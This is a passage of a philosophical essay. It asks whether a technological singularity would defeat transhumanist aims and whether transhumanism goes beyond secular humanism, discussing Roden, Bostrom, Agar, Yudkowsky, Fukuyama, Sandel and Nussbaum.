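For those who mainly want to escape ageing, the need for superintelligence depends on their age. If medicine keeps adding 0.2 years of life expectancy per year, someone with 60 years left has 75 years to wait for escape velocity, while someone with 10 years left has 12.5. The slow accumulation of therapies that de Grey describes has some chance of saving the first person, but the second probably needs something much faster. Bostrom similarly says that, other things equal, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy.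 Two people can therefore share every transhumanist belief but differ, because of their ages, about whether they need superintelligence.

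## Would a real singularity defeat the aims of transhumanism?

Someone with ten years left to live may need superintelligence to escape ageing, but this gives her a reason to want a singularity only if she can expect to like what it brings. If the singularity is a break that nobody can understand beforehand, she may have no way to tell whether she would like it.

### The argument from unintelligibility

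The argument has four steps:

1. People can aim at a future only if they can evaluate it, at least roughly, against the alternatives.
2. Nobody living before a complete break can evaluate what comes after it.
3. So nobody living before a complete break can aim at what comes after it.
4. Transhumanists aim to improve the human condition, so a complete break cannot be one of their goals.

This doesn't show that a break would be bad. It might turn out wonderfully, but nobody could have worked towards it for that reason.

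According to a 2017 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, the world after a singularity is as mysterious to us as whatever came before the Big Bang. People need data and something that stays fixed to estimate how likely an outcome is, and a complete break would leave them with neither. We might become masters of the universe or vanish from the earth, and we can't say which is more likely. The essay describes the future as "a perfect blank", like death, onto which people project their hopes and fears. Enthusiasts hear that anything might happen after a singularity and wrongly take this to mean that people will be able to do anything they like.

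Kurzweil seems to project some present-day human desires onto the minds that would follow a singularity. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) quotes his 2015 promise that "We're going to be funnier. We're going to be sexier". People wanted these things in 2015, but they may mean nothing to a mind a million times more powerful than ours.

However, the essay also counts extinction and enslavement as threats, so it assumes that we can evaluate some of the outcomes. We would still have no way to tell how likely each one is. Giving every possibility an equal chance doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A good outcome has a probability of one half if we list only good and bad outcomes, but one third if we list merging with the machines, enslavement and death.

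The essay also points out that people who expect a singularity because computers have improved exponentially are assuming that the future will resemble the past, just as people who expect slow and steady progress are. Anyone who trusts a trend right up to a complete break has to explain why no trend can be trusted immediately afterward.

The second premise also confuses understanding a technology with evaluating its results. In 1998 Damien Sullivan, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, remarked that he already heard people say that nobody can fully understand a Boeing 747. Passengers can still tell whether it took them to their destination. A superintelligence might cure ageing by a method that no biologist could follow, but its patients would eventually know that they had stopped growing old. For the premise to be true, we would have to be unable to judge the singularity's results,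 not just unable to understand its methods.

Transhumanists seem to want familiar things such as health, wealth and longer life, but the political scientist Charles Rubin (2009) argues that remaking humanity would change what these things mean, in ways we may not now be able to comprehend. A longer life is plainly good for a woman who wants to see her grandchildren grow up, but its value is much less clear for a mind that had no body or relatives and split in two to handle more work.

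### What insects know about people

The programmer Hal Finney had already questioned, in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, whether posthumans would be completely beyond our understanding. People often said that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and concluded that we could understand nothing about posthumans. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us proves little. He thought it fairer to ask whether insects cope with people about as well as with the rest of their world.

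Finney suggested that we might be able to predict some of what posthumans do, at a level we can understand, even if their thoughts were far beyond us. Many insects in effect do this with humans. Evolution has given butterflies a simple model of the world in which large animals are dangerous, and the model gives the right result for humans because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have all thrived in human company.

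His examples are all insects that did well. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, but it disappeared within about thirty years, probably because settlers farmed the river valleys where it laid its eggs. The settlers didn't know they were exterminating it, and no instinct could have protected the locusts from ploughs. A butterfly's rule about large animals works only as long as people behave like other large animals, and posthumans would be most dangerous to us when they did something new.

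Unlike locusts, people can notice that a rule has stopped working and think of another, which should help them if events move slowly enough. But transhumanists want to become posthuman, not only to live safely alongside posthumans, and Finney's argument is less useful for that. A cockroach may know when to run from a person without knowing whether it would be good to be a person, and people could be in the same position with posthumans.

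### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) calls a similar problem the "posthuman impasse". Our technology might one day produce posthumans, and the result might be marvellous or dreadful, so we ought to evaluate it in advance. We may be unable to do so if posthumans would be very alien, but it would be irresponsible to ignore them.

Roden starts by asking what would make a being posthuman. He uses the word more broadly than transhumanists do, since his posthumans need not have greater abilities than ours. He describes humanity as a huge network, the "Wide Human", of people and their languages, cities and machines. The parts depend on one another, as an air force needs pilots and mechanics, and people can multiply large numbers only because they have learned a system of numerals. Anything that depends on the network and contributes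 to it is part of it, including farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

According to the disconnection thesis, a descendant of any part of this network becomes posthuman if technical change allows it to leave the network and function on its own. A delivery robot that needs human engineers is still part of the Wide Human. If robots mined their own metal, built their own successors and no longer had anything to do with us, they would be posthuman, even if they were not very intelligent.

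Accepting the thesis doesn't mean endorsing any of this. *Posthuman Life*, a review of Roden's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts the transhumanists' ethical claim that enhancing humanity would be good with his purely metaphysical claim that posthumans could exist. One of his examples is the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical powers whose members can no longer reflect or act for themselves. Becoming like the Borg might be a disconnection even though few people would call it an enhancement.

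Disconnection also doesn't require an intelligence explosion and could happen slowly. Yet Roden thinks nobody can know what posthumans will be like before they exist, much as nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the computer industry from work on formal logic. He concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman, because only then could we evaluate them.

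People want to evaluate a future mainly so that they can decide whether to bring it about, which makes an evaluation much less useful if it requires creating posthumans first. By Roden's definition, posthumans could also continue without us, so if we disliked the beings we had made, we might be unable to stop them.

Roden considers the objection that we should be cautious instead. He replies that banning every technology with uncertain long-term effects would rule out nearly every decision, including a decision to give technology up. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm before a ban. He thinks this evidence won't be available until a disconnection is close, so even a cautious person has to approach one to judge whether it would be harmful.

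Roden's case is most convincing if disconnection is gradual. He imagines descendants who think together without sentences, and suggests that some of them might keep enough of the old way of thinking to talk to us. They could act as interpreters, telling us what the change was like while the rest of us could still refuse it. He also sees no reason to think that posthumans must be incomprehensible in principle, because he doesn't believe in a fixed human essence that would limit what people can understand. But interpreters would be useful only if they appeared before the change became irreversible, which might happen if it took three centuries but is unlikely if it took a week.

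### Goods that we cannot yet grasp

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) agrees that we may be unable to imagine posthuman life. He compares us to chimpanzees, who lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy. But he denies that transhumanists must therefore give up their present values for unknown new ones.

Bostrom relies on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. According to Lewis, your values are exactly the things you would want to desire if you knew them perfectly and were thinking as clearly as you could. A man who has been deaf from birth may not care about music, but if he would love it once he heard it, and would be glad to love it, then music is already one of his values. Bostrom suggests that some posthuman goods may be like this, so that people who seek them are pursuing their own ideals.

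If he is right, a future can be good by our standards even though we can't see that it is. But we can't use the theory to identify which futures are good. If we came to know some kind of posthuman life perfectly, we might just as well be horrified by it. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) argues that the only morally compelling answer to the title question is that posthumanity would be a better state, and finds Bostrom's defence of that answer badly deficient.

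Another problem is that the person judging posthuman life may no longer have the values she started with. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2010) writes to a present-day reader as a blissful posthuman, "a coming phase of you". As Weir notes, the letter promises that every second of this life would blow the reader's mind "had its amperage not first been increased". Her mind must therefore be altered before she can find out whether she likes this life, and the alteration could also change her tastes. If surgeons gave a woman a passion for counting grains of sand, her delight in it afterwards would not show that counting sand had been one of her values all along. Lewis's test requires us to separate learning about a good from being altered to enjoy it, which becomes harder as the surgery becomes more extensive.

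Bostrom's practical advice is more useful than the theory. He recommends a "careful, incremental exploration" of posthuman life, in which people learn from one another's experiences. This advice also shows what is wrong with the first premise of the argument from unintelligibility, because people reasonably decide to emigrate or have a first child without being able to evaluate in any detail the life that will follow. They can talk to others who have done it, and emigrants can often come home. Transhumanists can explore in the same way. A few volunteers might double their memory capacity, and everyone else could wait to learn how it affected them.

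Someone exploring in this way is trying to find out what is good and does not need to know where she will end up. But a complete break would leave nobody to report back and no way to return, so Bostrom's advice is a reason to avoid such a break.

### Saving you and saving *you*

Even a future that everyone agreed was good might not benefit someone who had hoped for it, if she didn't survive the changes needed to reach it. Patrick Hopkins names this problem in the title of his chapter in a collection on religion and human enhancement, *A Salvation Paradox for Transhumanism: Saving You versus Saving You*. Saving someone can mean rescuing her from a bad condition or keeping her in existence. A rescue usually does both, but if the bad condition is being human, a more thorough rescue may preserve less of the person.

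Metanexus' *Toward a Transhumanist Theology* distinguishes "low" from "high" transhumanists, which helps to show who should worry that a singularity would defeat their aims. Low transhumanists want to make the human body strong and invulnerable to sickness. They would be rather like Greek gods, with superhuman bodies and recognisably human feelings. High transhumanists want enlightenment and moral perfection, goals that count as high largely because present minds can't say clearly what they are. A low transhumanist can be fairly confident that she would still be herself after the treatment, but a high transhumanist can't, because she doesn't know what she is trying to become.

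Bostrom recognises the difficulty and compares it to an old one about heaven. If souls lose most of their earthly attributes before they are admitted, a sceptic may doubt that the people who arrive are the people who died. He answers that many enhancements would not threaten anyone's identity. Education can transform a person's mind, and a cure can add decades to her life, without ending her existence. He thinks adding abilities is safer than removing them, provided she keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings. He also notes that people care about more than their own survival, and might accept a change that preserved only the parts of themselves they valued most.

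Weir argues that this is not enough for people who want to replace the whole nervous system with artificial parts. He starts from two views of personal identity that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On the intuitive view, whether a future person is you is a deep fact with a definite answer. On the revisionary view, survival consists only of continuities, such as continuity of memory and character, and sometimes there is no definite answer, just as there may be none to the question of whether England was the same nation after 1066. Parfit thought that if the revisionary view is correct, it doesn't matter whether a future person is you.

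Weir thinks transhumanists need both views but can't hold both. They appeal to the revisionary view to explain how someone could survive as a pattern in a computer, but they need the intuitive view to explain why she should care so much about surviving.

One reply, from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, is that people who learn that survival is just continuity shouldn't stop caring about survival. He compares them to someone who loves cubes and shouldn't stop loving them after learning that they are simply six-sided solids with square faces. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably value it less when she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

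The amethyst is the better comparison, but it applies to everyday survival as much as to uploading. If the revisionary view is correct, only continuities connect you to the person who will wake up in your bed tomorrow. A transhumanist can therefore say she wants more of what people already get by living from one year to the next. But she can't say that how much she changes makes no difference, because Parfit thought the continuities matter less as they weaken. Weir concludes that anyone who values these continuities should prefer enhancements that leave human nature mostly as it is.

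Gradual change doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that a person keeps 90 per cent of her memories, projects and affections from each decade to the next. After a century she has about 35 per cent of them, and after five centuries about half of one per cent, which raises much the same doubt that Vinge had about immortal minds. But she has also lived for fifty decades, in each of which she was very like the person she had been in the one before, and she could have chosen to change more slowly at any point. If a singularity made the same changes in a week, she would lose just as much of herself without having lived those five hundred years.

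### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar wants people to stop well before that. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues against radical enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond anything human beings can now achieve. He does not object to moderate enhancement, which keeps them within or close to the present human range.

Agar thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may not be for members of another. Radical enhancement could therefore destroy much of what people now value and replace it with things that might not be valuable for them. For example, a marathon runner would probably welcome a treatment that took ten minutes off her best time. But a treatment that let her finish the race in ten minutes without getting tired would spoil the thing she loved, and she would have about as much reason to be proud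 as someone who had driven the course.

The runner refuses the second treatment because she knows exactly what it would do, so this argument doesn't depend on ignorance. It also doesn't depend on speed, so it counts against More's gradual surge as well as Kurzweil's merger.

Roden criticises how Agar separates humans from posthumans. Agar defines a species as a population reproductively isolated from others, so posthumans would appear when enhanced people could no longer breed with everyone else. Roden replies that such barriers would matter less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, and that the definition doesn't fit beings that don't reproduce sexually, which presumably include uploaded minds. He is right about the boundary, but the runner's loss doesn't depend on reproductive isolation.

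A more serious reply is that people regularly outgrow what they value, and are often better off for it. Few adults miss the games they loved at four. Bostrom could add that posthuman pleasures may already be among our values in Lewis's sense. But a four-year-old has not built a life around her games. A mother may have good reason to refuse even greater happiness if it required her to lose interest in her daughter.

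Agar's limit is also hard to maintain. Ten successive improvements of 20 per cent would multiply an ability by about six, even if each looked moderate to the people making it. Agar can answer that the limit should stay where human abilities are today. But people who had already had five of the improvements would lose nothing they valued by having the sixth, and they might wonder why their ancestors' abilities should restrict them. His argument is therefore more convincing as advice to people now than as a rule for their descendants.

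### Which singularities the arguments reach

The argument from unintelligibility is strongest against a complete break, the strong version of the event horizon. In 1998 Vinge himself claimed only that progress would become less understandable than before, and people can often evaluate things they understand poorly. The argument has little force against accelerating change, as long as people can still see what each new technology does for them.

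In the same message, Vinge noted that people who were uploaded and simply ran faster, a case of his weak superhumanity, "would not become much greater within themselves". They would look superhuman to everyone else but could judge their own lives much as they do now, so a person's view of a singularity may depend on whether she is inside it.

An intelligence explosion among machines need not defeat transhumanism either. If the machines reliably did what people wanted, they might produce treatments that doctors could test, even if nobody could follow the machines' reasoning. People could then accept moderate enhancements, one at a time, while the machines kept improving. Neither Hopkins's paradox nor Agar's objection would apply, because the people would have changed only a little.

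Even a singularity that everyone understood could defeat transhumanism if it replaced existing people. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that someone painlessly kills everyone now alive and replaces them with six billion new people very much like them. He thinks we should strongly resist this because "Human beings are not disposable", and he says that replacing the existing population with posthumans would be worse than giving people the chance to become posthuman themselves. He is willing to prefer that future generations be posthuman if their lives would be better, but not if existing people must be sacrificed for it. Those who think AI should succeed humanity might count such a replacement as progress, but a transhumanist who accepts Bostrom's conditions would count it as a failure, however happy the new beings were.

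## Without transcendence, is transhumanism anything more than humanism?

Suppose a transhumanist wants no intelligence explosion and would never sacrifice anyone now alive for better successors. She hopes medicine will keep people healthy for much longer and that safe treatments will improve their minds, one tested step at a time. A humanist might ask why she needs a separate name for this. The secular humanism that grew out of the Enlightenment already values human welfare, reason, freedom and progress, and few secular humanists have objected to medicine.

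### One rule for every age

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that transhumanism is simplified humanism, the same common sense without special cases. He starts with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line. Anyone who can save her should. He then describes a 45-year-old man whose illness will not kill him but will make his life much worse, and it is plainly good to cure him. Both judgements seem to follow from a rule that life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad.

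Yudkowsky applies the same rule to older people. It would be good to save a 95-year-old man from dying of old age, if anyone could, and to restore a 120-year-old woman to full health when she begins to feel slightly ill. Someone who would save the girl but not a 150-year-old has to add an exception to the rule and explain at exactly what age life stops being good, and why.

He treats intelligence the same way. In his example, a nine-year-old boy has an IQ of 120, and lead exposure will gradually reduce it to 110 unless someone acts. Nearly everyone would protect him. His sister's IQ is 110, and a safe treatment could raise it to 120. If 120 is better than 110 for the boy, it is hard to see why it would not be better for his sister.

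Yudkowsky sets no upper limit in either case. He leaves the question of whether anyone can live for a million years to experiment, and claims only that it would be good if they could. His argument doesn't require superhuman machines or rapid change, although he had spent years trying to bring about a singularity.

The argument is persuasive against any particular cut-off, but it doesn't show that there is no limit. A guest enjoying a dinner party may gladly stay for a fourth hour and still not want it to last a year, even though she can't name the minute when it would stop being fun. Yudkowsky could answer that she is free to go home. If people may likewise stop their treatment when they have had enough, his rule becomes that healthy life is good for as long as the person wants it, which most secular humanists could accept.

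The case of the sister has a different complication, which is that part of the value of a high IQ comes from being ahead of other people. Testers set the average at 100. If every child gained ten points, no more of them would get into the best universities. But they might still understand more of what they read, and some might cure diseases, which would benefit everyone.

### Turning the question round

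Many people would protect the boy and still feel that raising everyone's intelligence would end badly. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that this feeling often comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Most customers preferred the service they already had, including 60 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, unreliable one. In each group, fewer than 6 per cent wanted the other group's service.

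The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many people already had the service that suited them best. Bostrom and Ord think opponents of enhancement often rely on a similar coincidence. When someone objects to increasing a quantity, Bostrom and Ord ask whether decreasing it would be good. If the objector thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be about right.

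Their example for longevity is the US President's Council on Bioethics, which suggested in *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. The council added that it did not want to shorten lives and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. But average life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years over the previous century, and a council meeting in 1900 could have given the same warning about the longer lives people went on to enjoy.

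Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to leave human traits as they are. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes and higher doorways, and would gain very little. Evolution has probably also made the heart about the right size for the body. It is less likely to have produced the best level of intelligence for modern life, because a larger brain needed more food and made it harder for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, and these drawbacks matter much less now.

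To deal with worries about risk and the cost of change, they tell a story about a poisoned water supply:

1. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and people take it.
2. Years later the chemical begins to disappear. People will now become more intelligent than they were before the accident, unless someone puts poison back into the water.

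Almost everyone would take the therapy, and almost nobody would put the poison back. Yet the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any accident. Anyone who is happy with that result needs some other reason to object to the therapy.

The basic reversal test is weaker when the change is very large, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. Someone who rejects both 75 and 85 years of healthy life seems to think the best length is about 80. But someone who rejects both 40 years and 1,000 may think only that the best length is in between, perhaps 300. The test therefore gives her a good reason to accept the next increase, after which she can ask the question again, but it does not commit her to Yudkowsky's view that more is always better.

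### Better tools

More disagrees with Yudkowsky and thinks that transhumanism goes well beyond humanism in both its means and ends. He writes that humanists tend to rely only on education and culture to improve human nature, whereas transhumanists also want to change human biology.

The difference in means is the less important of the two. More himself quotes the leading French Enlightenment thinker the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in a book published in 1795, the year after his death, that human faculties might improve through better instruments or through changes to "our natural organization itself". Condorcet also thought that the length of human life might have no assignable limit. He did not know how to achieve any of this, and humanists of his time relied on schools largely because schools were the means available to them.

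Porter (2017) writes in *Bioethics and Transhumanism* that transhumanists commonly present the means as the main difference between their view and humanism. He thinks they claim continuity with older traditions partly to reassure people who find their project too radical. If the means are the main difference, transhumanism is little more than humanism. Yudkowsky thinks that as long as a remedy works, a rescuer has no reason to ask when it was invented, whether it is a stretcher, penicillin or gene therapy.

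Humanists may still care about how people are improved, because they care about freedom. A pupil can argue with her teachers and later reject what they taught her, but she can't argue with a gene her parents chose before she was born. This is a serious objection to designing children. It has much less force against an adult taking a drug to improve her own memory. It also counts against some methods of education, such as beating children until they agree.

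### How much change

In a 1998 email discussion, Hanson tentatively defined transhumanism as the idea that new technologies would probably change the world so much within a few centuries that many of our descendants would in many ways no longer be "human". This definition depends only on the size of the change and, like the Oxford English Dictionary's, leaves out whether the change would be good.

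The size of a change alone doesn't separate transhumanism from humanism either. In Condorcet's France, roughly a quarter of babies died before their first birthday, while today fewer than one in two hundred do. That changed the human condition enormously, and no humanist regrets it. If every step makes people's lives better, someone who cares only about people's lives has no reason to object to the total change.

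In Metanexus, More describes transhumanism as a form of meliorism, "like Enlightenment humanism", meaning that people can keep making life better without ever making it perfect. His principle of perpetual progress fits this description, though it may look like a bigger departure from humanism because it has no final goal. He invented the word "extropia" for a better society that always stays out of reach, to distinguish it from a utopia that people could one day finish building.

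The American philosopher John Dewey, a secular humanist, held much the same view. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, write that at first sight there is little in transhumanism that Dewey had not already supported in some form. They quote a 1925 passage in which he praises engineering and medicine for expanding life, and says that the richer meaning they bring is even more precious than the added control. Dempster (2016), in *Pragmatism, Growth, and Democratic Citizenship*, bases an ideal of citizenship on Dewey's theory of human flourishing, which Dewey called "growth". Dewey even said that growth itself was the only moral end. Transhumanists therefore share the idea of perpetual progress with at least one famous humanist.

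Dewey and More disagree about what should change. In a 1938 article on whether human nature changes, Dewey wrote that people's basic needs, such as food, movement and company, had probably never changed and never would. But he thought culture could change almost everything about how people meet them. For example, a society might teach people to satisfy their love of a fight through sport or politics instead of war. By contrast, More wants people to be able to alter the needs themselves, so that someone who disliked her own aggression could remove it.

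He can propose this because he thinks we owe human nature no allegiance. His ends therefore differ from those of some kinds of humanism, but not all. In 1486 the Renaissance humanist Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he had no fixed form and could shape himself into something brutish or something divine. More treats Pico as a forerunner, although Pico meant change through philosophy and contemplation, not surgery. The philosopher Susan Levin, whose work Porter discusses, rejects another supposed forerunner, Prometheus. She argues that he gave people fire so that they could thrive "as the kind of being we are", and that the myth assumes a gap between humans and gods that people will never close.

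Humanism can mean caring about what is good for people, whatever they are like, or treating human nature as the standard for what is good. Yudkowsky's argument works for the first kind, since his rule does not require the patient to remain human. Julian Huxley tried to satisfy both with the phrase "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

### Whose good counts

Transhumanists usually judge how much a being matters by its qualities, such as whether it can feel, think and be aware of itself, not by its species. Max More says they would give a similar status to humans, animals, cyborgs, machine intelligences and aliens with similar abilities. Many humanists have moved in the same direction, so this is less of a break with humanism than it sounds. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk.

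Dewey was less willing to go this far. Guernsey writes in *Post-humanist pragmatism* that Dewey insisted throughout his life that humans were exceptional, although his theory of language allowed for a wider view.

Judging beings by their abilities is also risky for humans. Porter describes the philosopher Joseph Vukov's proposal to count a being as a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced mental capacity. On this view, a man with severe brain damage is still a person because humans can normally reason, and an intelligent robot might be a person too. But Porter points out that posthumans might set the standard for "advanced" far above anything humans can do. A rule based on the capacity to suffer would protect humans better, because the presence of more intelligent beings doesn't make a person's pain any less severe.

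Negro (2025), in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, argues that transhumanists and posthumanists, though very different groups, have both moved away from humanism. Posthumanists, in Negro's sense, are mostly literary and cultural theorists who reject humanism and the idea that human beings are at the centre of everything. By "posthuman" they mean a new way for people to see themselves, as animals closely connected to their surroundings and tools, and some say we have always been posthuman.

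Negro compares transhumanists and posthumanists to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. He thinks both groups were responding to the collapse of an old view of humanity. Copernicus showed that the earth is not the centre of the solar system, Darwin showed that humans share ancestors with apes, and Freud showed that people are not fully in control of their own minds. Transhumanists reacted by trying to improve the flawed human being, while posthumanists tried to replace the idea of the human being.

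This account plausibly explains why the two groups share so much vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that transhumanism has moved beyond humanism, because the picture that collapsed was mainly about humanity's place in the universe. People can accept Darwin and still think that human welfare, freedom and reason matter most, as most secular humanists do.

Negro also argues that the two views are compatible, since an enhanced woman could see herself as posthumanists recommend. That is true, but it doesn't show that the views are related.

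Dropping the species requirement can still lead to conclusions that humanists would reject. More's original definition is about continuing the evolution of "intelligent life", and it doesn't require that life to include us. Someone who cares only about how much intelligence there is might be content if machines replaced everyone. Someone who thinks that every feeling being matters, including those now alive, would not be. This second view extends humanism to more beings rather than replacing it with a different goal, as the first does.

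### Inherited quarrels

James Hughes thinks the best evidence of transhumanism's ancestry is in its arguments. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) describes it as one of a family of Enlightenment philosophies, with internal conflicts that are three hundred years old. He lists seven of them in the abstract of *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism*. For example, reason can't justify itself without assuming its own value, and people who want reason to govern may be tempted to let experts rule instead of voters. Transhumanists also disagree, as Enlightenment thinkers did, about markets, democracy, and whether moral rules are the same for everyone.

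The inheritance is clearest in the conflict over progress. Condorcet thought progress would never reverse as long as the earth kept its place in the universe and no general catastrophe occurred. A generation earlier, Diderot wondered whether everything might end as a large, motionless sediment. According to Hughes, transhumanists were full of Condorcet's optimism in the 1990s but became more cautious after the dot-com crash of 2000. One passage in the Transhumanist Declaration had warned against technophobia and needless bans as well as disasters. In 2009, Hughes and other members of the Humanity+ board replaced it with one that gave much more space to the risks.

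Another of the seven conflicts, about the self, is more damaging for transhumanists than for other humanists. Since Hume, some Enlightenment thinkers have doubted that anyone has a single self that lasts through time. A doctor can share this doubt and still treat patients, because the pain she relieves this week is real either way. But someone who wants to live for a thousand years is relying on having a self that lasts that long.

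A critic in The New Atlantis thought Hughes had conceded too much. The critic argued that if reason can't justify itself, a transhumanist who clings to Enlightenment values is only exercising a will to power. Hughes replied in the comments that he supports these values because societies that follow them have more happiness, wisdom and peace than the alternatives. This is a thoroughly humanist answer. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that happiness is the right test, but any defence of a set of values has to start from some assumption.

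Transhumanism's humanist origins do little to settle whether it is more than humanism. Bostrom writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanism has roots in rational humanism, and the historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon notes that transhumanists use this respectable ancestry to make their views seem legitimate. Marxism also has roots in the Enlightenment, but few people would call it nothing more than humanism.

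### Humanists who object

Hughes distinguishes critics who share the Enlightenment's assumptions from those who don't. Someone who fears that enhancement threatens the soul is arguing from outside those assumptions. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues mostly from within them, since he is defending equal rights.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argues that people differ in looks, talent and character but share a human essence, "Factor X", on which their equal dignity depends. He thinks it comes from reason, language and emotion together rather than from any one of them. He therefore wants to protect the whole range of our evolved nature from modification. In 2004 he called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas and warned that equality might be its first victim, because enhanced people might claim more rights than everyone else.

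But equal rights have never required equal ability. Thomas Jefferson, who failed badly to live by this principle, wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people or their property. The same would be true of someone much cleverer than Newton. Fukuyama has a stronger argument if he means only that enhanced people would be tempted to forget this. Powerful groups have often found reasons to think that others matter less, and a large biological difference would give them another.

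Enhancement could also increase inequality if only the rich could afford it. Bostrom and Ord ask whether slight brain damage among the rich would then be an improvement. Hardly anyone would say yes, which suggests that the gain in equality would not be worth the loss of ability. But a humanist doesn't have to choose between enhancement for the rich alone and no enhancement at all, and Bostrom and Ord themselves mention providing it cheaply through public health care.

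Fukuyama's other argument is that our good qualities depend on our bad ones. He thinks, for instance, that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If that is true, anyone who wants to keep love has a reason to leave jealousy alone, whether or not human nature is sacred. Researchers could test this, and the answer might differ from one trait to another.

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects more to the attitude behind enhancement than to its results. In his 2004 essay *The Case against Perfection*, he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts and stay "open to the unbidden". Choosing a child's traits, he argues, expresses a drive to master what we ought to accept. He also thinks people share their good fortune more willingly when they know talent is partly luck. If parents could buy talent, successful people might believe they deserved everything they had and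 blame the disabled for being disabled.

Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel's view may pass their test, because he seems to think that parents already control their children too much and would welcome less control. His argument is a good warning to parents who want to design a champion violinist. It gives a woman of seventy much less reason to refuse a drug that would keep her memory sharp, since she is not designing anyone else and Sandel does not object to medicine that heals.

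The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a more direct reason for wanting to remain human. She discusses Odysseus, who refuses the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality and goes home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum thinks many human virtues make sense only for beings with human limits. A god who can't die, for example, can't risk his life for a friend. Her theory of human capabilities lists what people must be able to do and be to live well, which includes being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2023) uses this theory to set limits on how far technology should transform us.

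These three thinkers defend equality, parental love and courage without relying on revelation. Secular humanists also value these goods, so humanist values alone do not commit anyone to transhumanism. A humanist would also have to believe that these goods would survive the changes transhumanists propose, or that what people gained would be worth more.

### From curing disease to replacing the brain

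A series of changes, starting with curing disease, shows where humanist reasons begin to fail. All of these critics accept curing disease. A cure for cancer would help people live the lives they already want, and they can welcome it without believing anything unusual about human nature.

Living to 120 is only a little harder to justify. At least one person has already done it: Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122. If everyone could expect to live that long, mostly in good health, Nussbaum's normal length of life would increase, as it has since 1900. Even Agar's moderate enhancement would probably include living to 120.

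The reasons for living to 1,000 are still humanist ones. A healthy woman of 400 who wants to see next summer has the same reason to live as a healthy woman of 40. She could also still be brave, because she could drown even if she didn't age, and she would have more years to lose than Odysseus did. But there are also humanist reasons against such long lives. A steady population of eight billion people who all live to 80 has 100 million births a year, and more than a fifth of its people are under 18. If everyone lived to 1,000, the same population would have room for only eight million births a year, and fewer than one person in fifty would be under 18.

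Yudkowsky's rule leaves this out because it applies to one life at a time. A world with so few children might have fewer new ideas and much less of what many people enjoy most. It doesn't follow that anyone should let the 400-year-old die. Most of us would think it monstrous to kill healthy adults to make room for babies, and people might settle other planets or accept a larger population. But it does mean two humanists could agree on all their values and still disagree about whether living 1,000 years would be better for everyone than living 120.

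Replacing the brain raises a different problem. More says that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a woman's mind and personality might continue if surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with synthetic parts that did the same work. A writer in Philosophy Now thinks gradual change helps in general, because people spend their whole lives building a stable sense of themselves from what happens to them.

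Suppose this woman has Alzheimer's disease, and each artificial neuron replaces a dying one. If the functionalists are right, she goes on recognising her children, and the treatment is as humanist as a cure for cancer. If they are wrong, she slowly dies while a machine learns to imitate her. Humanism is a view about values, so it can't settle this question about minds. But it does imply that the answer matters, and that doctors should be very sure of it before they operate.

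Suppose that a healthy woman wants to replace her brain for another reason. She hopes to become a mind that has no interest in her children, music or anything else she now loves, but that explores states of consciousness no human has ever known. Bostrom has called "the exploration of the posthuman realm" the core transhumanist value. Wilson (2021) argues in *The Transhumanist Philosophy of Charles Sanders Peirce* that this value closely resembles what Peirce, another American pragmatist, regarded as the highest good. Peirce thought that inquiry aims at truth, which people would reach only at an ideal stage of thought, and Wilson concludes that present humans should try to evolve into posthumans who could reach it.

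If she expects to enjoy the exploration and would recognise it as good for her, a humanist who cares only about people's good can still support her. But she may think that such a mind ought to exist even if it benefits no one. That reason isn't humanist, though it may be a good one, just as an explorer may have a good reason to risk her life for a discovery without thinking the risk is good for her health. Her reason doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's rule, because everything on his list, such as health, beauty, fun and learning, is something people already recognise as good.
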